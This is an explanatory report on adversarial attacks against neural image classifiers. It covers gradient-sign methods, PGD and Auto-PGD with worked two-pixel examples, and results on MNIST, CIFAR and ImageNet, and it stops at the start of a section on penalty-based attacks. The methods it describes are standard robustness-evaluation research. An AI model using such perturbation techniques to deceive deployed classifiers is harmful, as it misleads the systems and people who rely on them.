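# Gradient-sign, DeepFool and universal adversarial attacks on neural image classifiers

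## What an attack on an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "7" or "whale". An adversarial attack is a procedure that changes the picture slightly, often by less than a person can see, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and its pixel-by-pixel difference from the original is called the perturbation. Later attacks on neural networks build largely on four families that appeared between 2013 and 2017. Gradient-sign methods change every pixel in the direction that increases the network's error. Penalty-based optimisation balances the size of the change against its effect. DeepFool steps towards the nearest border between two labels. Universal perturbations are single patterns that cause errors on most images.

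Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the phenomenon in deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one of their examples, they added a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog, and AlexNet, which had set a record in image recognition in 2012, labelled the dog an ostrich. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) reprint the example in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that networks with a different architecture or different training images often misclassified the same altered pictures. Success on a network other than the one the attacker computed the perturbation for is called transfer.

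Attacks on simpler classifiers are older. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field's first decade, traces the earliest systematic ones to spam filters with linear decision rules. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, but dating from 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues then used gradients to attack small neural networks and support vector machines, a standard classifier before deep learning. They got a classifier to label a handwritten 3 as a 7, and they disguised malicious PDF files by adding keywords common in harmless ones.

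### From pixels to a label, and back again

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Colour images have three numbers per pixel. The other two collections in this report are CIFAR-10, which has small colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

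The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the label is the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal, and the label changes when the image crosses it.

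Training a network requires a measure of its error, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A forward pass through the network computes the loss, and a backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer to find how the loss depends on each weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and extends the chain rule to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, which contains, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has.

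Biggio and colleagues write the calculation out for a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1. If vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit k, hₖ the output of that unit and wₖ its weight in the final sum, then

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

When the network is very confident, g is close to 0 or 1, so the factor g(1 − g) and the gradient are both close to zero. In the PDF experiments, plain gradient descent stopped after a few steps on most malicious files for this kind of reason, which made the neural networks look much more robust than the support vector machines. Evasion became far more frequent once the researchers added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, which showed that the earlier result had overstated the networks' advantage.

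### Measuring the size of a change

The measured size of a perturbation r depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(r₁² + r₂² + …), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value. A limit on the ℓ2 norm lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little, while a limit on the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker change every pixel by the full amount. Some attacks use the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, or ℓ0, which is the number of pixels changed.

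Goodfellow and colleagues justified ℓ∞ by the limited precision of digital images. These often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not react to a perturbation that is smaller than that at every pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and declined to choose among the three norms because no norm matches human perception well.

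The limit on a perturbation's size, or budget, is easy to misread because papers scale pixels differently. A common budget is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which means eight grey levels. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, write the budget as ξ and keep pixels on the scale from 0 to 255, so their ℓ∞ budget of 10 is about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. Their ℓ2 budget of 2,000 is about 4% of the average ℓ2 norm of an ImageNet photograph, which is about 50,000 on the 0 to 255 scale.

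### Greatest loss, or smallest change

With a norm in hand, an attacker can pose either of two problems about an image x with correct label y. A fixed-budget attack looks for the worst error within a limit:

maximise loss(x + r, y) over r, subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖r‖ over r, subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

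In both formulations, x + r must remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The benchmark paper *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats them as two ways of balancing a small perturbation against a confident mistake, because a more confident mistake generally takes a larger perturbation.

The problem an attack should solve depends on its purpose. Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can stop a sample that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold a little, so an intruder does better to go as far past the boundary as the limit allows. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to measure robustness, so they sought the smallest perturbation and treated any overshoot as measurement error. They define the robustness of a classifier at an image as the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted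 label, and the robustness of the whole classifier as that length divided by the ℓ2 norm of the image, averaged over images.

No exact formula is known for either problem on a deep network, so every attack described here approximates the solution. A successful attack is therefore more conclusive than a failed one. If an attack changes a label with a perturbation of norm 0.3, the smallest perturbation that changes it has norm at most 0.3. If the attack fails at 0.3, the image may be safe at that norm, or the search may have stalled, as it did on the PDF files. Carlini and Wagner explain that attacks give upper bounds on robustness, while a lower bound requires a proof, which is much harder to obtain.

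### A linear classifier, worked by hand

For a linear classifier both problems do have exact answers, and a toy case is enough to show how much hangs on the norm. Take an "image" of two pixels and the function

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2

with label A where f is positive and label B where it is negative. (With two classes, f plays the part of the difference between the two logits.) At x = (1, 1) the value is 2, so the label is A. The gradient is the weight vector w = (3, 1) at every point, and the decision boundary is the line f = 0.

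In ℓ2, the shortest path to a line is perpendicular to it. The formula in *DeepFool* is r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂², which here gives −(2/10)·(3, 1) = (−0.6, −0.2). This moves the point a distance of 2/√10, or about 0.632, to (0.4, 0.8), where f is 0. Moving slightly further in the same direction changes the label to B.

The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so the second pixel's change can grow from −0.2 to match the first pixel's without increasing the norm. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches the boundary moves both pixels by |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁ = 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5, each against the sign of its weight. It reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.5) and has an ℓ2 length of 0.707.

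| Perturbation | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.2), best in ℓ2 | 0.632 | 0.6 |
| (−0.5, −0.5), best in ℓ∞ | 0.707 | 0.5 |

So each answer is larger than the other when measured in the other's norm, by 12% in one case and 20% in the other. The best direction depends on the norm, and an attack built for one norm will look inefficient in a comparison that uses another. Under the ℓ1 norm, the best answer would be a third one, which lowers only the first pixel, by 0.667. Something close to that happened in the PDF experiments, where the distance was the number of added keywords. Against a linear support vector machine, the attack of Biggio and colleagues kept adding the most heavily weighted keyword until it reached its cap, and five to ten additions were almost always enough.

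The toy case also shows how the two problems differ. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a fixed-budget attack lowers f from 2 to 0.8 and fails. With a budget of 0.6, it uses the full budget and lowers f to −0.4, well into label B. A minimum-norm attack moves in the same direction but stops at a perturbation size of 0.5, where f reaches 0.

The required changes are much smaller when the image has many pixels instead of two. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and f is again 2. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary falls to 2/784, about 0.0026, which is less than one grey level. The ℓ2 distance is 2/28, about 0.071. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large change, so a linear model with enough inputs is bound to have adversarial examples.

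On real networks, the choice of norm accounts for part of the difference in perturbation size between attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step designed for ℓ∞, on a small convolutional network for MNIST. FGSM's perturbations were five times as large as DeepFool's in ℓ2. When the researchers ran DeepFool in its ℓ∞ form and measured both attacks in ℓ∞, the ratio fell to 2.6, and the remaining difference is due to the methods themselves.

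### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

An attack's reported results mean little without its threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may alter. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. An attacker can always carry out an untargeted attack by running a targeted one against every other class and keeping the result closest to the original image. Carlini and Wagner regard a direct untargeted search as a faster and often less accurate version of this procedure. They report targeted results for a random class, the easiest class and the hardest class, and these results can differ considerably.

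In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the network's weights and compute gradients. A black-box attacker cannot, and must either query the network and use its outputs or attack a substitute model and hope the attack transfers to the target. A substitute can work even with little training data. In the PDF study, the attackers trained theirs on 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detector had, labelled by querying the detector. They evaded the detector only slightly less often than with full knowledge.

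Fixed-budget attacks are usually scored by success rate, the share of test images on which the attack produces a wrong label with a perturbation no larger than ε. Robust accuracy is the share the network still labels correctly. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, because images the network misclassifies without an attack also count as errors. Results for minimum-norm attacks are usually reported as a mean or median norm. Cinà and colleagues note that the median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. A full list of minimum norms gives the success rate at every budget, whereas a single result at ε = 8/255 gives it only at that budget.

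Researchers define the fooling rate differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues count the images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. Akhtar and colleagues count the perturbed images that are misclassified. The difference matters most for weak classifiers. CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, mislabels 42.6% of unperturbed validation images, so a perturbation of zero would score 0% by the first definition and 42.6% by the second. This report uses the first definition from here on.

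In a universal attack, the attacker looks for a single pattern v, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, that changes the classifier's label when added to at least a share 1 − δ of all images from some source, such as natural photographs. The attacker has to keep v within the bound ξ but does not have to find the smallest v that works. Once v is found, attacking a new image takes one addition per pixel value and no gradient computation.

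The table describes the four families in these terms. It lists DeepFool as untargeted only, following the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely available collection of attack code.

| Family | Problem it solves | Norm | Wrong label | Images per perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign methods (FGSM and its repeated forms) | Greatest loss within a budget | ℓ∞ in the standard form | Any, or a chosen one | One |
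| Penalty-based optimisation (L-BFGS, Carlini–Wagner) | Smallest perturbation that produces the wrong label | ℓ2 for L-BFGS; ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ for Carlini–Wagner | A chosen one | One |
| DeepFool | Smallest perturbation that changes the label | ℓ2, with versions for other norms | Any | One |
| Universal perturbations | A pattern within a budget that reaches a set fooling rate | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | Any | Many |

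## The gradient-sign step and its repeated forms

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It changes the image in the way that would be optimal if the network were linear near that image. Later versions take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient before each one, so they rely on the linear assumption only over shorter distances.

### Deriving the step

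Close to an image x with correct label y, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss after a perturbation r:

loss(x + r, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ

Here g is the input gradient at x and n is the number of pixel values. The first term does not depend on r, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. An ℓ∞ budget allows each rᵢ any value between −ε and ε, whatever happens to the other pixels, which lets the attacker maximise the terms one at a time. The product gᵢrᵢ is greatest when rᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation for the approximated loss is therefore

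r = ε · sign(g)

and it raises that loss by ε‖g‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Computing it costs two passes. The same gradient serves for every ε, so an attacker can try ten budgets without a second backward pass. An ℓ2 budget ties the pixels together, and the same derivation then gives r = εg/‖g‖₂, which keeps the proportions of the gradient as well as its signs.

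The linear classifier from the previous section, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2, gives f = 2 and label A at the point (1, 1). The cross-entropy loss for label A is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and its gradient at this point is about (−0.36, −0.12). Both signs are negative, so FGSM lowers both pixels by ε and f becomes 2 − 4ε. With ε = 0.4, f falls only to 0.4 and the attack fails, but with ε = 0.6, f falls to −0.4, the value found earlier, and the label changes to B. The loss is curved, but it rises whenever f falls, so the perturbation that lowers f most also raises the loss most. FGSM therefore gives the exact worst case for logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out.

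Taking the sign discards the length of the gradient. A confident network has a very small input gradient, which stalled plain gradient descent in the experiments on PDF files. FGSM still moves each pixel by the full ε unless its gradient entry is exactly zero.

### The linearity argument and the first results

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the step and argued that it works because deep networks are largely linear. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity for their vulnerability. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum w·x over n inputs, and m is the average absolute weight. Adding the perturbation ε·sign(w) to x changes the sum by ε‖w‖₁ = εmn. For a given m, this change grows in proportion to n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

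With ε = 1/255 (one grey level) and m = 1, the change is about 3 for an MNIST digit and about 590 for a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 1, a random pattern of +ε and −ε typically changes the sum by ε√n, or about 0.1 for the digit.

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks are close enough to linear for a perturbation designed for a linear model to work on them too. They noted that designers make networks behave linearly because this makes them easier to train. For example, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive inputs on unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, and units with S-shaped responses are usually tuned to stay in the nearly straight middle of the curve.

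Their first experiments supported this prediction. The table below includes a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

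These results are from 2014, on undefended networks, and the perturbation budgets are large. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, which is clearly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to rescaled images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. To illustrate a change too small to see, they showed a single ImageNet photograph at ε = 0.007 and gave no error rate. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) later reported a similar result on a convolutional network for MNIST, where FGSM at ε = 0.3 cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

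Goodfellow and colleagues also examined linearity more directly by moving one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and plotting all ten logits of a maxout network against ε. The curves consisted of visibly straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. They then attacked a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near stored centres and so is far from linear. It mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%.

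### Objections to the linear explanation

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) first challenged the dimension argument. They agreed that the change in the weighted sum grows with n, but argued that the weighted sum grows too, so the ratio between them stays the same. The 784-pixel example in the previous section kept f at 2 while the number of pixels rose. If f had risen in proportion, the distance to the boundary would not have shrunk.

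To test the point, Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, once at 28 × 28 pixels and once at 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was almost the same, 0.164 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones, even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

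This experiment is less conclusive than it seems, because enlarging a digit adds pixels that nearly repeat their neighbours, so the classifier's score was almost bound to grow with the image. In networks with random weights, more dimensions do make the attack easier. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) considers inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input values. The output stays near 1 in size, and the paper proves that one gradient step of length about 1 is enough to reverse its sign. That step is only about 1/√d of the input's length, so its relative size shrinks as d grows. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the proof to fully connected networks with more layers. It also compares this account with an older geometric argument that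 almost every point in a high-dimensional region lies near the region's border. The geometric argument explains why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why one gradient step is enough to find them. Trained networks are neither random nor fed with enlarged digits, so neither result carries over to them directly.

Tanay and Griffin's second objection, which is harder to answer, is a counterexample with two classes of 100 × 100 images. In both, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine separates the classes perfectly by ignoring the left half. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and the result looks halfway between the classes to a person too. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is artificial, but it shows that a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs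 can have no adversarial examples, so linearity and high dimension are not sufficient on their own to cause them.

They also doubted that the linear models and the deep networks of 2014 had the same weakness. The perturbation that fools a linear model on MNIST is visible and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, while the one that fools GoogLeNet on a photograph is faint and looks like noise. Their explanation is that a decision boundary can lean along directions in which the training images hardly vary. This does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but it can bring the boundary very close to them.

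Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are linear over the distance an attack covers. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and they developed an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line passes from one region to the next. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, generally more than a line of equal length in a random direction, so the networks were not exactly linear over that distance. They could still have been nearly linear, because neighbouring regions can have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line and found an average error above 250%.

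An earlier study, *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), reported that convolutional networks are close to linear for small perturbations of the image regions that contain the recognised object. A linear model fitted near the image had errors orders of magnitude smaller than those from assuming that the network is linear everywhere.

FGSM can succeed without either kind of linearity. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in loss from x to x + r is exactly r·ḡ, where ḡ is the average gradient along the line between them. The attack therefore raises the loss whenever sign(g), computed at the original image x, has a positive dot product with ḡ. The gradient can change a great deal along the line and still leave that product positive, so the high error rates of 2014 are weaker evidence for near-linear networks than Goodfellow and colleagues took them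 to be.

Robust networks are another difficulty for the linear explanation. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same distance. If excessive linearity caused the vulnerability, these more linear networks should be easier to fool. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) mentions a similar earlier observation and describes it as apparently contradicting the linear view. For a linear classifier, the ℓ∞ distance from an input to the boundary is |f|/‖w‖₁, so even a perfectly linear function is hard to fool if its weights are small compared with its score. This suggests a possible resolution, that a network's steepness matters more than its linearity.

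Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report that there is still no consensus on the mechanism. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so that changing one feature disturbs others. In small artificial models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they tested only whether training for robustness altered superposition, and it did. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops a related account. It starts from the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as linear directions among their internal activations, so it still relies on a form of linearity. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*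 (2026) instead attributes the problem to the high dimensionality of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a concept.

### Where one step fails

Enlarging a single gradient-sign step can add little to its effect. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3. Accuracy fell by half at the smallest ε, two grey levels out of 255, and stayed at about the same level until ε was sixteen times as large, at 32. It drifted towards zero only as ε approached 128, by which point the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well.

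A two-pixel example with a curved score shows how this can happen. Let r₁ and r₂ be the changes to the two pixels, starting from an image with both pixels at 0.5, and let the difference between the logits of A and B be

f = 20(r₁ − 0.15)² − r₂ + 0.2

As before, positive f means label A. At the image, f is 0.65 and its derivatives are −6 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so raising either pixel lowers f. FGSM raises both by ε. But raising the first pixel lowers f only up to 0.15. Beyond that point, the gradient computed at the image has the wrong sign for that pixel. The table compares one large step with repeated steps of 0.1 that each use a fresh gradient.

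| Largest pixel change | One FGSM step | f | Repeated steps of 0.1 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.15 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.05 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.35 | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.05 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.15 |

At ε = 0.4 the single step leaves f higher than at the start. The repeated version changes the label on its third step, because at (0.2, 0.2) the derivative for the first pixel has become positive and the attack reverses the direction in which it changes that pixel.

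FGSM fails here for every value of ε, so shortening the single step does not help. Along the FGSM direction, f has a slope of −7 at the image and a second derivative of 40, so it reaches its minimum of 0.0375 after a step of 7/40 = 0.175 and stays above zero.

*SORA* (2026), a method for fast adversarial training (training a network on attacked images), sets its step size by a similar calculation. It treats the loss as a quadratic function and estimates the curvature from the change in the gradient between two points. If the formula gives a negative step, which would not help raise the loss, the method takes the largest step the budget allows.

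The initial gradient direction can also be misleading. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations whose inner product with the gradient at the original image was negative, so the linear approximation predicts a lower loss for them. They also found that larger perturbations agreed less with the initial gradient. An attack that computes the gradient only once cannot reach such points.

### The basic iterative method

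Kurakin and colleagues introduced the obvious remedy under the name of basic iterative method. Starting from x₀ = x, it repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where gₜ is the input gradient at the current image xₜ and α is the step size. The clip function compares every pixel with the original image. It returns any value that has moved by more than ε to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. With ε = 10, for example, a pixel that started at 250 can move anywhere between 240 and 255.

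They set α to one grey level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps (20 passes) for ε = 8 and 20 steps (40 passes) for ε = 16. This rule of thumb gives each pixel enough steps to reach the edge of its range, with a few to spare for changes of direction, and keeps the amount of computation manageable.

In the ImageNet test this attack did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48 grey levels. Above that it stopped improving, and FGSM overtook it by adding enough noise to obscure the image. A targeted variant picks the label the network considers least likely for the image and subtracts the sign of the gradient of that label's loss, so each step makes the label more probable. This variant did more damage than the untargeted attacks at small budgets, making the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε. It also produced stranger mistakes,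 such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane, while the untargeted methods often only confused two breeds of sled dog.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues recognised the repeated step as a standard algorithm from constrained optimisation, projected gradient descent (PGD). The name refers to descent because the algorithm lowers the negative of the loss. The full attack, as the software library *Torchattacks* (2020) writes it out, is

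x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly from −ε to ε

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

The projection Π replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. In ℓ∞, this amounts to the clipping used in the basic iterative method. In ℓ2, it shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε and keeps its direction. The ℓ2 step also uses the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign.

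In practice, PGD's new feature is its random start, which lets an attacker run it many times and keep the result that is worst for the classifier. Without it, the attack would start at the original image and follow the same path every time.

Mądry and colleagues used restarts to study how the loss varies within the budget. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, with perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, but their final losses were almost equal. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find a perturbation with a much higher loss than PGD does, and that a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks.

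"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports accuracy figures showing that more steps and restarts can strengthen PGD somewhat. At ε = 0.3, an MNIST network trained against PGD had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps. Twenty restarts lowered the PGD figure to 90.4%, and increasing the steps to 100 lowered it to 89.3%. So although typical losses barely differ between starts, the starting point determines whether the attack succeeds for a few images in a hundred. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 grey levels, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps and 45.8% after 20.

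The number of steps needed depends on their size, and researchers have moved towards larger totals. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, from a uniform random start. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step size and allows up to 1,000 steps, a number that evaluation guides have long recommended. The last column of the table gives the number of steps multiplied by the step size, in units of ε. Moving a pixel from its original value to the edge of its range takes a total of 1, and moving it from one edge to the other takes 2.

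| Attack | Step size | Steps | Passes | Total movement available, in units of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 8 grey levels | 1 grey level | 10 | 20 | 1.25 |
| PGD on MNIST, ε = 0.3 (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.01 | 40 | 80 | 1.33 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, ε = 8 grey levels (Mądry and colleagues) | 2 grey levels | 7 or 20 | 14 or 40 | 1.75 or 5 |
| PGD in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | ε/4 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
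| PGD with the long limit (Doldo and colleagues) | ε/4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 250 |

With the MNIST setting, a pixel that starts near one edge cannot reach the other in a single run, which may be one reason longer runs and restarts still helped there.

Most successful attacks need very few steps. On an undefended ResNet50, a common ImageNet network, Doldo and colleagues found that successful attacks took a median of three steps at ε = 4/255. Their version of PGD starts at the original image, so after three steps no pixel has changed by more than three quarters of ε. Among the images that PGD fooled, the median was also three on eleven of the twelve defended networks they tested, and two on the twelfth. Long runs are for the images that are not fooled early, because nobody can tell in advance which of them would be fooled after several hundred steps.

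Many of those long runs are wasted because PGD with a fixed step can return to a point it has already visited. The same point always gives the same gradient, so the attack then repeats the same sequence forever. This happens in the two-pixel example if the budget is 0.22. Steps of 0.1 lead to (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2) and then (0.1, 0.22), where the projection limits the second pixel to 0.22. The attack then alternates between (0.1, 0.22) and (0.2, 0.22), with f = 0.03 at both points. The point halfway between them, (0.15, 0.22), has f = −0.02 and would change the label, but steps of 0.1 always skip it.

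Doldo and colleagues stop an attack as soon as it returns to a point it has already visited. This leaves the measured accuracy unchanged and reduces the number of steps by about 90% on four of their five ImageNet networks, but by less than 2% on two of their four CIFAR-100 networks.

### Auto-PGD

The attacker can escape the cycle in the example by changing the starting point or halving the step. From (0.03, 0), steps of 0.1 lead to (0.12, 0.22) on the third step, where f is −0.002. A step of 0.05 leads from either point of the cycle straight to (0.15, 0.22). *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) automated step halving in Auto-PGD, or APGD.

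They saw three faults in ordinary PGD. A fixed step size does not guarantee convergence, even on simple concave functions, and the result depends heavily on the size chosen. The attack proceeds the same way whether the user allows 25 steps or 1,000. It also does not adjust to whether the loss is still rising. In APGD, the user chooses only the number of steps, N. The method works as follows.

1. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. The attack first computes z = Π(xₖ + η · sign(gₖ)). It then moves to Π(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)), where the last term is momentum, a share of the previous move.
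2. At fixed checkpoints the attack reviews its progress. The first comes after 22% of the steps. Each interval after that is shorter than the one before by 3% of N, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. The attack halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves η if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and η did not change there, a condition meant to catch cycles.
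4. After each halving, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

The large early steps explore the whole box, and the small late ones climb to the nearest peak. Because the checkpoints are fractions of N, a longer run also explores for longer. Each step takes two passes, as in PGD, so the usual 100-step run takes 200. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses the rule with the same starting step of 2ε.

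Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD reduced robust accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 of the networks. The average gain was small, with a mean robust accuracy of 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the strongest fixed-step version, which used momentum and steps of ε/4. APGD uses only gradients, so its advantage is still evidence against the conjecture that fixed-step PGD is as strong as a gradient-only attack can be.

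Changing the loss helped more. Cross-entropy fails when a network is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, the one case in which taking the sign does not help. On one CIFAR-10 defence, nearly all gradient entries were zero and PGD achieved little. Croce and Hein divided all the logits by a constant, which leaves every label as it was, and the same attack then gave a much lower and more accurate figure. To remove this dependence on scale, they proposed the difference of logits ratio,

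DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, the maximum runs over the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, or adding one to them, leaves the ratio unchanged. With this loss, APGD brought the average robust accuracy down to 48.53%, and the best fixed-step version reached 50.47%. The new loss was thus worth four to five points, and the automatic step size one or two.

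Doldo and colleagues dispute even that advantage. They ran both attacks for 500 steps per image on seven CIFAR networks, using the cross-entropy loss. Fixed-step PGD lowered accuracy more than APGD did on five of the seven networks, and by between seven and eleven points on four of those. Gaps that large are hard to reconcile with the average difference of less than one point in the earlier comparison, and different software or settings could explain them. They used an existing implementation of APGD without adjusting it, and they do not claim that APGD is always the weaker attack. They recommend running PGD with cycle detection first and using slower attacks only on the images that the network still classifies correctly.

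*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) refines the step size further. It uses AdaGrad, a method for training networks, to give each pixel its own step size based on the gradients that pixel has received so far, and it shrinks all the steps as the attack proceeds. The paper presents this method as an extension of PGD with guaranteed convergence. However, if the loss has many peaks, an attack can converge to one that is not the highest.

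## Penalty-based optimisation: L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner

Penalty-based attacks look for the perturbation with the smallest norm that makes a classifier output a wrong label chosen in advance. Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet this way in 2013. Carlini and Wagner reworked almost every part of the method in 2016 to test a defence that had stopped the earlier attacks.

### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

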